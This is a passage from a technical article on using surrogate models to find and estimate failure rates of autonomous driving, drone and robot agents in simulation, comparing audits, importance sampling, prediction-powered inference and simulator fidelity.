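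The surrogate is also likely to miss failures outside its training data, although distance from the data is only a warning sign. The pass/fail classifier ranked scenarios with unseen parking slots worse than chance, so a tester working down its list would reach many failures late or never. For starting positions beyond the training range, the classifier scored the failing scenario higher than the passing one in 58% of pairs. The world model did so in 81%, about as often as on familiar scenarios.

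The log may also contain no examples of some types of failure. When Biagiola and Tonella trained agents on easier versions of the tasks and dropped the first 30% of each log, only 17 failures were left in Parking and 13 in Driving. Thirteen examples can't cover many of the ways a car might leave the road. In the main Humanoid experiment, the log had 270 failures, but hill climbing still found new failures that covered more kinds of falling than the recorded failures did when replayed.

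A search may also miss some regions entirely, even if it finds many failures. In Sorokin and colleagues' cut-in scenario, failures from the surrogate-guided search covered 17% of the groups, while those from the search using only the detailed simulator covered 83%. The surrogate-guided search therefore missed most of the known kinds of failure, which could not be detected from its own results.

### One surrogate for several drone missions

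Reusing a surrogate on a new task can take it outside its training data without the tester noticing. Shrinah and colleagues trained their drone surrogate on 80% of 2,716 random obstacle layouts, all for a mission with one straight flight path. To use it on another mission, they took one straight segment of the new route and rotated and shifted it to line up with the original path. The obstacles moved with the segment, so the surrogate received a layout in the same form as its training layouts and needed no retraining.

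The geometry carries over exactly, but the drone may behave differently because its speed and heading when it enters the segment depend on the earlier part of the route. Other segments may also cross the area with the obstacles, and the surrogate has no information about them.

| Mission | Times the route crosses the obstacle area | Typical prediction error | Selected tests that proved critical |
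|---|---|---|---|
| Training mission (held-out layouts) | 1 | 0.50 m | Not applicable |
| CS4 | 1 | 0.71 m | 49% |
| CS2 | 2 | 1.35 m | 34% |
| CS5 | 3 | 1.46 m | 42% |

Shrinah and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the extra crossings, and the pattern fits. But reuse may not explain all of the increase. The 0.50-metre error comes from randomly generated layouts, while the other errors come from layouts the surrogate had selected for their low predicted clearance. This selection favours layouts whose danger the surrogate overestimates, so the error would probably have risen somewhat even on the original mission.

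The study doesn't report whether reuse caused more false positives or more missed failures. The typical error doesn't show whether predictions were too high or too low, and the simulated tests can reveal only false positives. In 452 of the 900 layouts simulated across all missions, the agent finished without coming within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, and in another 73 it ran out of time.

The search may still have missed failures. The surrogate predicts the smallest clearance along one segment. If the drone flies that segment the same way, the smallest clearance over the whole route can be lower than this but not higher. A layout with a predicted clearance of 3 metres could therefore be critical because the drone passes close to an obstacle on its way back. The generator also kept obstacles inside a zone around the selected segment, so the search never tried many of the layouts in which the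 smallest clearance occurs on another segment.

The existing data may already be enough to estimate the surrogate's miss rate on the training mission. About 543 layouts were held out for that mission, and about a tenth of all the random layouts were critical, so roughly 53 of the held-out ones should be critical. The miss rate is the share of those critical layouts with a predicted clearance above 1.5 metres. For the other missions, someone would have to simulate a random sample of the layouts predicted to be safe.

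### Random and targeted audits

Most runs in a random audit pass, so testers may prefer to audit only the predicted passes that look suspicious, such as scenarios that score just below the threshold, have uncertain predictions, or are of a kind that earlier tests hardly covered.

Near misses are a good place to look for failures the surrogate missed. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for moments in a simulated drive when the car came close to failing, then reruns the simulation from those moments with small changes. Drives that ended without a failure contained many near misses, and minimal changes often turned these into failures. An audit that records only passes and failures would leave out these near misses.

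To target rarely tested situations, the tester has to know which situations the tests have covered, and this information may also come from a surrogate. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, trained a small model to label recorded drives with 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across the car's path. It labels a scene in about 7 seconds, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for a person, with an average recall of 79% and a precision of 82%. When it misses a conflict, the tester may run extra tests on a situation already covered. A wrongly reported conflict is worse for an audit, because the tester may skip a situation that the car has never faced.

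Targeted audits should find more failures per run than random ones, but the failure rate they measure applies only to the scenarios they target. Suppose a tenth of the predicted passes are borderline, and 5% of these and 0.62% of the rest fail. The overall failure rate is then the 1.06% used above. In 300 runs, an audit of borderline cases finds about 15 failures and a random audit about 3. A tester who took 15 in 300 as the failure rate for all predicted passes would overstate it almost fivefold. If the developers then fixed every borderline failure, a second targeted audit would find none, even though more than half of the failures the surrogate originally missed were outside the borderline cases.

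A random audit gives a failure rate for the predicted passes directly. A mixed audit can also give one if every predicted pass has a known, non-zero chance of selection and the tester reweights the results, as Yang and colleagues did in IRTest. Results from scenarios chosen by hand can't be reweighted this way, because nobody knows how likely each scenario was to be picked.

A tester who wants both a failure rate and a good list of failures can run the random sample first and report its failure count separately. The tester can then run scenarios similar to each missed failure to see whether the surrogate was wrong about one scenario or a whole group. All of these results can be used to refit the surrogate, but testing the refitted version fairly requires a new random sample.

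## Computing a failure rate when the surrogate errs

An audit measures how often the agent fails in scenarios that the surrogate predicts it will pass. The agent's overall failure rate must also include the predicted failures, with each scenario weighted by how often the agent will meet it in use. A tester can compute this rate from predictions and real runs in several ways, and one example is enough to compare them.

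Suppose a tester draws 10,000 scenarios from the operating distribution, and the agent would fail in 200 of them. The surrogate has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 100 of the failing scenarios and 490 of the 9,800 passing ones. The tester runs the agent in all 590 flagged scenarios and confirms 100 failures. The tester could report any of the first three percentages below.

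| Percentage | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% predicted to fail | 590 / 10,000 | How often the surrogate flags a scenario |
| 16.9% of flagged scenarios confirmed | 100 / 590 | The surrogate's precision |
| 1.0% confirmed overall | 100 / 10,000 | Flagged real failures, as a share of all scenarios |
| 2.0% | 200 / 10,000 | The agent's failure rate, which the tester doesn't know |

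The 5.9% does not use any results from the real runs. The tester could raise the threshold until the surrogate flagged exactly 200 scenarios, and the total would be right even if most of the flags were wrong. Something similar happened in the Humanoid log that Xu and colleagues relabelled, where false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out, so the total was almost right even though individual scenarios were misclassified.

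The 1.0% is more useful because every failure in it is real, so the failure rate among the 10,000 scenarios is at least that high. But the 1.0% is the failure rate multiplied by the surrogate's recall, so it changes when the surrogate does. A new surrogate with 90% recall would raise it to 1.8%, and a team tracking this number would think the agent had become almost twice as likely to fail.

### Failure shares in a targeted test set

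The 16.9% comes from scenarios that the tester chose because they looked dangerous. The difference is even larger when a search picks the scenarios. In Parking, Xu and colleagues' best search found new failures in 29% of its proposals, while the same agent failed in 1.4% of the logged scenarios they re-ran. A better search would raise the 29% without any change in the agent.

Yang and colleagues give a formula for the failure share in IRTest, where ε is the share of random runs:

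failure share = ε × failure rate + (1 − ε) × precision

The agent in the example fails in 14.0% of the tests when ε is 20% and in 9.5% when ε is 50%. Neither figure is the agent's failure rate. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, likewise explains that a tester who deliberately oversamples risky scenarios can't treat the share of failures as the real-world rate.

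A tester can still compute a failure rate from IRTest's results by reweighting them. With a genetic algorithm or hill climbing, the tester has to draw a separate sample to compute the rate, because nobody knows how likely each scenario was to be chosen.

### Working back from known error rates

A tester who knows the surrogate's recall and false-positive rate can calculate the failure rate from the share of flagged scenarios, without new runs. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models as judges of other AI systems, calls it the standard tool for correcting a noisy classifier.

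Let b be the failure rate, r the recall, f the false-positive rate and P the share of scenarios flagged. The flags consist of the failing scenarios the surrogate catches and the passing ones it gets wrong:

P = r × b + f × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (P − f) / (r − f) = (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05) = 2.0%

The result is correct because the error rates are exact. If the tester assumes a false-positive rate of 4%, the formula gives 0.019 / 0.46, or 4.1%. An assumed false-positive rate of 5.9% gives zero, and a higher one gives a negative failure rate. An error in the recall has a smaller effect. The result is 2.6% with a recall of 40% and 1.6% with a recall of 60%.

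The false-positive rate has a large effect on the estimate because one percentage point of the passing scenarios is 98 scenarios. If the tester assumes 98 fewer false alarms, about 98 more flags count as real failures, and correcting for the 50% recall roughly doubles that number.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small. When failures are rare, the numerator is also a problem because it is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

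Measuring the false-positive rate f accurately enough takes many runs, because an error of one point in f moves the computed failure rate by about 2.2 points. To reduce the standard error of the failure rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) to 0.42 points, the tester would need the real outcomes of about 12,800 passing scenarios. Counting the failures in 1,090 random runs gives the same accuracy.

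The formula therefore makes sense only if the error rates come from earlier work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a tester can in principle reuse them for other models, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. This is plausible for a judge, which reads what each model has produced, but it does not carry over to most surrogates. A pass/fail classifier sees only the scenario, so its flags don't change when the agent does. If the developers fix 50 of the 100 flagged failures, the failure rate drops to 1.5%, but the same classifier still flags 590 scenarios and the formula still gives 2.0%. With old error rates, it can only return the old agent's failure rate. (A simple simulator that runs the actual driving software is an exception, since its verdicts change with the software.)

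The correction is more useful when the agent stays the same and the distribution of scenarios changes. If a surrogate flags 8% of the scenarios in a new city, the formula gives a failure rate of 6.7%. This assumes the surrogate has the same recall and false-positive rate as in the old city, which is doubtful if the new streets are unlike those in the training data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to a language model's judgments about scientific reviews, lists the assumption of constant error rates among its limitations.

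To account for uncertainty in the error rates, that study redraws the counts behind them 10,000 times, applies the formula each time and builds a confidence interval from the results. Its calibration set contained 94 negative cases, the equivalent of passing scenarios. In the example here, 94 passing scenarios would give a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points in the false-positive rate and 4.9 in the failure rate, so a true failure rate of 2% could not be distinguished from zero.

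An estimate of zero is also not evidence that the agent is safe, because no correction can recover the failures a surrogate missed when it flagged nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, the automatic check flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the formula gave an estimate of zero or less.

### Confirming every flag and auditing the rest

It is safer to measure both groups directly. The tester confirms all the flagged scenarios, audits a random sample of the others, and adds the two parts:

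estimated failure rate = C/N + (1 − P) × m

Here C is the number of confirmed failures, N is the number of scenarios drawn, and m is the share of audited scenarios that fail. In the example, 100 of the 9,410 predicted passes are missed failures, or 1.06%, so an audit of 500 will find about five. The estimate is 1.0% + 0.941 × 1.0%, or 1.9%.

If the 10,000 scenarios stand for the whole operating distribution, the only uncertainty comes from the audit:

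standard error = 0.941 × √(0.0106 × 0.9894 / 500) ≈ 0.43 percentage points

The 590 confirmation runs and the audit add up to 1,090 runs. If the tester had ignored the surrogate and run 1,090 random scenarios, the standard error would have been

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,090) ≈ 0.42 percentage points

The surrogate did not make the estimate more accurate, because more than half the runs went to checking the flagged scenarios, which contained only half the failures. That left 500 runs to look for the other half among the 9,410 unflagged scenarios. Using the surrogate did uncover far more failures, about 105 instead of 22, which is a large gain for developers who want to fix them.

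Raising the surrogate's recall reduces the standard error much more than lowering its false-positive rate does. With 90% recall and the same false-positive rate, the surrogate flags 670 scenarios and misses only 20 failures. The standard error after an audit of 500 unflagged scenarios falls to about 0.19 points. Random testing would need about 5,300 runs to match that, compared with the 1,170 used here. With 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, the tester saves 392 confirmation runs, but the standard error is still 0.44 points.

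### Importance sampling

A tester who only wants the failure rate doesn't need to confirm every failure the surrogate predicts. The tester can instead use importance sampling, as in IRTest, running risky scenarios more often than they occur in use and reweighting the results.

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x under the operating distribution and q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. Let y(x) be 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it passes. The failure rate is

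b = Σ p(x) y(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × y(x)

The right-hand side is an average over scenarios drawn from q, with each outcome multiplied by a weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x). After n runs, the estimate is therefore

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) y(xᵢ)

A scenario that the tester picks four times as often as it occurs gets a weight of one quarter. The estimate is right on average for any sampling distribution q that gives every failing scenario some chance of selection. Under that condition, a poor surrogate doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make it vary widely from one set of tests to the next.

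The use of this method with a failure predictor learned from an agent's own training began with Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They show that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √s(x), where s(x) is the probability that the agent fails in scenario x. The square root appears because the same scenario can pass in one run and fail in the next, so even the riskiest scenarios give noisy results. In practice, the surrogate's prediction stands in for s(x), and the procedure is short:

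1. Draw a scenario from the operating distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √s(x). Otherwise, discard it and draw another.
3. Run the agent in the scenario. If it fails, add 1/√s(x) to a running total.
4. At the end, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of √s(x) over a large random set of scenarios, which requires only predictions.

Uesato and colleagues counted how many runs random testing and importance sampling each needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. For a simulated car that must not hit the wall of a track, random testing needed 11,000 runs and importance sampling needed 750. For a humanoid robot that has to stay standing, the numbers were 510,000 and 15,000. A factor of three is a loose target, since an agent that fails once in 110,000 runs could appear to fail once in 330,000 or once in 37,000, but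 even a rough figure is useful when failures are this rare. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in random testing, so a tester could not have ranked those 36. The version chosen using importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

The saving is much smaller in the 10,000-scenario example. Flagged scenarios fail 16.9% of the time and the others 1.06%. The square roots of these probabilities are 0.41 and 0.10, so the tester should run each flagged scenario about four times as often as an unflagged one. Flagged scenarios then make up 20% of the runs. With 1,090 runs, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points instead of 0.42, so the tester needs 27% fewer runs for the same accuracy.

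Low recall limits the saving. A surrogate that missed half the failures could cut the number of runs by only about half, even if it never raised a false alarm, because the tester would have to find the missed failures by random search. To cut the variance 34-fold, matching the reduction in runs for the humanoid, a surrogate that only flags or passes scenarios would need to catch about 99% of the failures while flagging 0.5% of all scenarios.

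### When the surrogate scores a dangerous region as safe

If the tester draws new scenarios until the surrogate has flagged 1,090 and runs only those, about 185 will fail. Each result has a weight of 0.059, the share of scenarios that the surrogate flags, so the estimated failure rate is 1.0%. The standard error is 0.07 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 1.1%. The true rate is twice as high, but nothing in the results shows that the estimate is too low, because the failures that the surrogate missed had no chance of being selected.

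A very low score has almost the same effect as a score of zero. A scenario with such a score is rarely chosen but gets a huge weight when it is, so most sets of tests underestimate the failure rate and a few greatly overestimate it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that scoring some scenarios too low will often lead to an underestimate when runs are limited. They argue that their surrogate must have covered the possible failures, since the estimates would otherwise have varied far more. A tester with only one set of results can't check this the way they could, by repeating the whole estimation many times and comparing it with millions of random runs.

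*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the danger that an estimate can be too low yet appear precise when the search has missed some failures. It analyses a system with a single random input that fails when the input is either very high or very low. Suppose the input follows a standard normal distribution and the system fails above 3 or below −3. The true failure rate is 0.27%. If the search has found only the high failures, the tester may shift the sampling distribution to centre on 3. Half the runs then fail, and after 10,000 runs the estimate is about 0.135%, with an apparent error of only 2% of that value. A run below −3 would raise the estimate, because its weight would be at least 730,000, but this happens only about once in a billion runs.

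The same thing happened in their experiments. In a two-dimensional problem with two separate failure regions, a standard method that adapts its sampling distribution found only one of them. It underestimated the failure rate by about 50%, even though its apparent error was below 5% for most of the settings tested. Another widely used method underestimated the rate by 30% to 40%.

Arief and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They assume that if the agent fails in one scenario, it also fails in any scenario that is more extreme in every respect, so a passed test shows that all scenarios milder in every respect are safe too. They train a classifier and adjust its threshold until the region it calls safe lies entirely within the region that these passed tests cover. They then use importance sampling to estimate how likely a scenario is to fall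 outside the classifier's safe region. Because everything outside counts as a possible failure, a weak classifier makes the bound too high but never too low.

They applied this to a car that follows another at a safe distance, where harder braking by the car in front should generally be more dangerous. They estimate that checking that the crash rate is below one in 100 million would take about 400 seconds with their method and 3.7 months with random simulation. The guarantee depends on the assumption about order, which holds only approximately for this car. The assumption seems unlikely to hold for the parking task, where no goal slot is more extreme than another in every respect.

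### Defensive mixtures

A simpler protection is to keep some of the runs random. In a defensive mixture, the tester draws a share α of the scenarios from a targeted distribution t(x), built with the surrogate, and the rest from the operating distribution:

q(x) = α t(x) + (1 − α) p(x)

The second part alone makes q(x) at least (1 − α) p(x), so the weight has a ceiling:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x) ≤ 1 / (1 − α)

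With α at 50%, no result can have a weight above 2. IRTest's sampling rule is a defensive mixture in which α equals 1 − ε. The table shows the effect of different values of α in the example, assuming that t(x) contains only flagged scenarios and the tester makes 1,090 runs.

| Targeted share α | Weight if flagged | Weight if not flagged | Standard error | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.42 points | 22 |
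| 15% | 0.29 | 1.18 | 0.36 points | 46 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 2 | 0.44 points | 103 |
| 80% | 0.07 | 5 | 0.68 points | 152 |
| 100% | 0.06 | never run | 0.07 points, around the wrong value | 185 |

Targeting a larger share of tests always finds more failures, but raising that share above about 15% makes the estimate less accurate. At 80%, which leaves the 20% random share that Yang and colleagues recommend for finding failures, the tests find an average of only about two failures that the surrogate missed. Each adds 0.46 percentage points to the estimate. About one set of tests in nine finds none, and the tester then reports roughly 1.0%. A defensive mixture limits the weights and makes such underestimates less likely, but a small random sample still provides little information.

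Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a defensive mixture to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for any finite number of runs. They first fit a Gaussian process to real results, mostly from scenarios near the predicted boundary between passing and failing. They then enclose the predicted failures in a simple geometric shape and draw the targeted scenarios from inside it. With a probability of at least 1 − β, the failure rate is no higher than

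estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

Here V is the variance of the weighted results and W is the upper bound on the weights, 1/(1 − α). The last term is the penalty for the heavier weights.

For a braking car whose failures all lay in one small region, the surrogate-based bound approached the true rate much faster than the usual bound from random runs, and the choice of α hardly mattered. For a drone that had to stay within a range of heights, the surrogate captured only some of the failures. After a million runs with α at 15%, the surrogate-based bound was 1.38% and the bound from random runs was 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%.

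The formula gives a loose upper bound when there are few runs. In the 10,000-scenario example, with α at 15%, 1,090 runs and 95% confidence, the bound is 3.9%. A tester who finds 22 failures in 1,090 random runs can use the ordinary binomial bound, which is 2.9%. More runs lower both bounds, but the weighted bound stays higher because the formula has to hold for almost any distribution of weighted results. At 95% confidence, the weighted bound would be lower only if the surrogate cut the variance by more than 60%, and here it cuts it by 27%.

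Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing and importance sampling side by side as another safeguard. If the random runs find at least several failures, the tester uses their result. Otherwise, the tester uses the importance-sampling result. This at most doubles the number of runs. It does not help when failures are too rare for random testing to find and the surrogate has missed an entire region of them.

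### Prediction-powered inference

The surrogate can also improve an estimate without influencing which scenarios the tester runs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. For a failure rate, the tester scores N scenarios from the operating distribution and runs the agent in another n drawn at random. With s(x) now standing for the surrogate's verdict, 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, the estimate is

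estimated failure rate = average of s(x) over the N scenarios − average of (s(x) − y(x)) over the n runs

The first average is the share of scenarios the surrogate flags, 5.9% in the example. The second is the amount by which the surrogate overstates the failure rate, which averages 3.9% in random runs because 4.9% of scenarios are false alarms and 1.0% are missed failures. Subtracting the second from the first gives a failure rate of 2.0%. This method is correct on average however bad the surrogate is, and survey statisticians have long called it the difference estimator.

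The real runs must be chosen at random. If the tester used the 590 confirmation runs instead, the surrogate's average error would be 83%, and the estimated failure rate would be −77%. The surrogate also must not have been trained on the random runs.

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (s − y) / n + variance of s / N)

Predictions take so little time that N can be large enough to make the second term negligible. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently checked such intervals and found that they contain the true value at the stated rate. It also found that treating predictions as real data gives invalid results.

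Valid intervals can still be wide. In the example, s − y is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.059 − 0.039², or 0.0575. The variance of the real outcomes alone is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. Using the surrogate therefore makes the variance about three times as large, so the tester would have done better to ignore the predictions.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by letting the data decide how much the predictions should count. For a failure rate, the estimate becomes

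average of y over the n runs + λ × (average of s over the N scenarios − average of s over the n runs)

With λ at 0, the tester uses only the real runs, and with λ at 1, the original method. When N is large, the variance is smallest at

λ = covariance of s and y / variance of s = 0.00882 / 0.0555 ≈ 0.16

This value is the difference between the failure rates of flagged scenarios (16.9%) and the others (1.06%), or about 0.16. The best weighting therefore counts a flag as a 16-percentage-point increase in the chance of failure, while the untuned version counts it as certain failure.

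The share of variance removed is the squared correlation between prediction and outcome, which here is about 7%. With 1,090 random runs, this reduces the standard error from 0.42 to 0.41 percentage points, which saves fewer than 80 runs. The tester must also estimate λ from the same runs, which contain only about 22 failures, so the real saving may be smaller.

The savings are disappointing in large part because failures are rare. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests its sample-size formulas on simulated outcomes that occur 20% to 40% of the time, with classifiers that are 70% to 90% accurate. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of failures and 90% of successes would save about 53% of the runs if the failure rate were 20%. It would save about 12% if the rate were 2%, because most of its flags would be false.

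### Finding failures and measuring their rate

The table compares the methods that use real runs, each with 1,090 of them.

| Method | Standard error | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs, no surrogate | 0.42 points | 22 |
| Confirm all flags, audit 500 others | 0.43 points | 105 |
| Importance sampling, 15% targeted | 0.36 points | 46 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 0.73 points | 22 |
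| Prediction-powered, best weighting | 0.41 points | 22 |

A surrogate can be very useful for finding failures but add little to measuring their rate. In the example, a flagged scenario is about eight times as likely to fail as a random one, so a tester looking for failures should use the flags. But the rate also depends on the half of the failures that the surrogate missed, and the tester can't estimate their number from the flags.

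Confirming the flagged cases and auditing the rest seems the best default, since it finds nearly five times as many failures as random testing with almost the same accuracy. Importance sampling with a small targeted share is better if estimating the failure rate matters most, or if failures are so rare that random runs find almost none. Prediction-powered inference suits a tester who already has a random sample of real runs, because the predictions slightly improve the estimate with almost no extra effort. I would reserve Rogan and Gladen's formula for rough checks.

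### Figures to report

A reader can judge a failure rate only if the report also shows how the tester chose the runs. The entries below assume that the tester in the example confirmed all the flags and found five failures in the audit.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenarios drawn, and from what distribution | 10,000 from the operating distribution, with its source |
| Scenarios flagged | 590 (5.9%), with the surrogate's version and threshold |
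| Flagged scenarios run and confirmed | 590 run, 100 failures (16.9%) |
| Audit of predicted passes | 500 run at random, 5 failures (1.0%) |
| Estimated failure rate | 1.9%, 95% interval 1.4% to 3.2% |
| Estimated recall | 52%, 95% interval 31% to 71% |
| Method | Confirmed failures plus scaled-up audit |
| Failures found by other searches | Listed separately and left out of the rate |

The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because five failures are a small count. It leaves out the small uncertainty from drawing the 10,000 scenarios. With importance sampling, the report should also give both α and the largest possible weight, along with the number of failures found among unflagged scenarios. If that number is zero or one, the estimate may be far too low, whatever its standard error.

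According to DNV, a bound on the failure rate holds only if the simulator or test set-up resembles the real system closely enough, the assumed operating distribution is appropriate, and the statistical method's requirements are met. A tester can state these conditions alongside the number, as in "If these 10,000 scenarios represent normal use, the agent fails in about 1.9% of scenarios in this simulator, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 3.2%."

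## When the confirming simulator is itself a model

In most of the studies so far, the target environment was a simulator. A confirmation run shows what the agent does in that simulator, but a detailed simulator is itself a model of the physical world, much as a surrogate is a model of the simulator. A simulated car can crash where a real car would not, or avoid a crash that a real car would have.

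### What can differ from the physical world

Sensor data are the hardest part to reproduce. If the simulated images are too clean, the agent may pass a test that it would fail with glare or camera noise. If the simulated images look unlike the agent's training images, the agent may fail only in the simulator.

Some testers leave out the sensor data altogether. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) describes a fast stand-in for the software that detects objects in laser-scanner data. From each road user's position, speed, size and visibility, the stand-in predicts whether the real detector would notice that road user and what position it would report. This cut computing time by a factor of 20. But the stand-in works only from objects that exist, so tests with it would never show a car braking hard for a phantom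 object and getting hit from behind.

A simulator can get vehicle dynamics wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, sent the same commands to a small physical car and to its simulated copy. The simulated car's turning radius was 14% too small on right turns and 45% too small on left turns, perhaps because the simulator had been calibrated on right turns. Turning too tightly can hide a failure if the simulated car stays in its lane on a bend where the real car would run wide, or create a false one if it cuts a corner that the real car would take cleanly.

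The simulator's time step can also affect whether a test fails. For one of their driving systems, Sorokin and colleagues ran the detailed simulator in steps of 0.15 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2.1 metres per step. Their braking test counts a failure if the car is still moving less than a metre from a pedestrian. A simulator that measures the distance only once per step can miss a brief violation. If the driving software receives its data one step late, the car starts braking about two metres later and may fail for that reason alone.

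The behaviour of other road users is usually scripted. In the same test, the pedestrian starts to cross when the car reaches a set distance, and walks at a set speed. A real pedestrian might see the car and step back, so the script can produce a collision that would not happen on a street. A real pedestrian might also hesitate in the middle of the road, and the scripted test can't show how the car would react to that.

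### Agreement between a simple and a detailed simulator

Sorokin and colleagues trained SimFusion's classifier on 592 scenarios, which also show how often a simple simulator agrees with a detailed one. They also compared the two simulators' traces, because a pedestrian who takes a different path in each could change the verdict for reasons unrelated to fidelity.

The simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Most of these matching verdicts were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, or about 10 of the 592.

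For a tester who wants to confirm failures, the 1.7% of scenarios that failed in both simulators matters more than the overall agreement. The simulators disagreed on somewhere between 21.5% and 37.7% of all scenarios, depending on the mix of the two driving systems. So of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 4% to 7% failed in both. Overall agreement is much higher because most scenarios passed in both simulators.

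To get a better balance of passes and failures, Sorokin and colleagues combined random scenarios with ones from a search, so these percentages don't describe ordinary driving.

The footnote contradicts the paper's text on missed failures and false alarms, and its precision and recall figures also imply the reverse of the reported agreement rates, about 62% for Autoware Mini and 78% for FrenetiX. It is safer not to use the precision and recall figures until someone recomputes them from the raw results.

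### Repeating the tests on a physical car

Lambertenghi and colleagues compared simulated failures with those of their small physical car. They tested two driving systems that had to follow an indoor track and avoid obstacles. One was a neural network that steered directly from camera images. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them.

Each system drove in up to four settings, ranging from pure simulation to fully real. In the second, the physical car drove with simulated sensor data. In the third, called mixed reality, the physical car's software received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track.

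| System and test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
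| Depth sensor, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the second row, the simulator produced a failure that the real car did not have. Repeating the run in the simulator did not expose the error, because the simulated car failed all five times. The simulated images probably caused the failure, since the physical car also failed every time it received them and never failed with real images.

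The third row shows the opposite error. The unfamiliar room had a different floor colour, narrower lane markings and a cluttered background. The camera-based system left the track every time in reality and in mixed reality, but never in simulation.

For the depth-sensor system, Lambertenghi and colleagues isolated the cause by giving the path planner the true positions of the obstacles, so that it no longer depended on the sensor. The real car then completed all eight runs, and the average distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The simulator had not reproduced the system's errors in detecting obstacles, while its own errors in vehicle dynamics made little difference here.

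Where failures happen matters as well as how many there are. In mixed reality, the depth-sensor system hit obstacles at the same place as in the real runs. With simulated sensors, it hit a different obstacle and left the track somewhere else, so those two failures were poor evidence for the real ones.

The study was small, with one toy-sized car on two indoor tracks. If the depth-sensor system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, four failures in 16 runs would still all occur in simulation or all in reality about 8% of the time. The study shows that both kinds of error happen, but a few layouts can't establish how common they are on full-size cars. It also goes further than earlier tests with small robots, which, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues, mostly documented a gap between simulation and reality without isolating its causes.

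### Keeping only the failures that simulators share

Physical tests are slow, so some researchers check failures in a second simulator and keep only those that occur in both. The most recent example is MultiSim, from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. It tests lane-keeping neural networks on pairs of simulators chosen from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey.

These simulators can give different verdicts even on simple roads. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same network stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in BeamNG and Donkey. MultiSim therefore runs every candidate road in two simulators and favours roads where the car strays far from the lane centre by a similar distance in both. It then runs a selection of the shared failures five times each in the third simulator, and counts a failure as valid only if the car fails all five runs.

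On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. Much of this difference may come from how the percentages are calculated. To count as valid, a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two other simulators. MultiSim's failures had already recurred in a second simulator, so they only had to recur in a third. Suppose 70% of failures in one simulator recur in a second, and 70% of those recur in a third. The single-simulator search would then score 49% and MultiSim 70%, even if both had found the same roads.

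The results are less favourable when measured by the number of valid failures. For DAVE-2, the simplest of the three networks, searching in Udacity alone found the most, and the best pair found about as many. Running a search in one simulator and then checking its failures in the others can therefore work just as well.

The results also depended heavily on the network. When BeamNG and Donkey agreed on a failure, Udacity confirmed it 99% of the time for DAVE-2 and 98% for a second network, but only about 25% for a third. The high figures may be partly due to Udacity itself. According to the study, its car steers less sharply than those in the other simulators, so it may leave the lane on many roads. A simulator in which the car always failed would confirm every predicted failure. A tester can check for this by also running the car in Udacity on some roads where it passed in BeamNG and Donkey.

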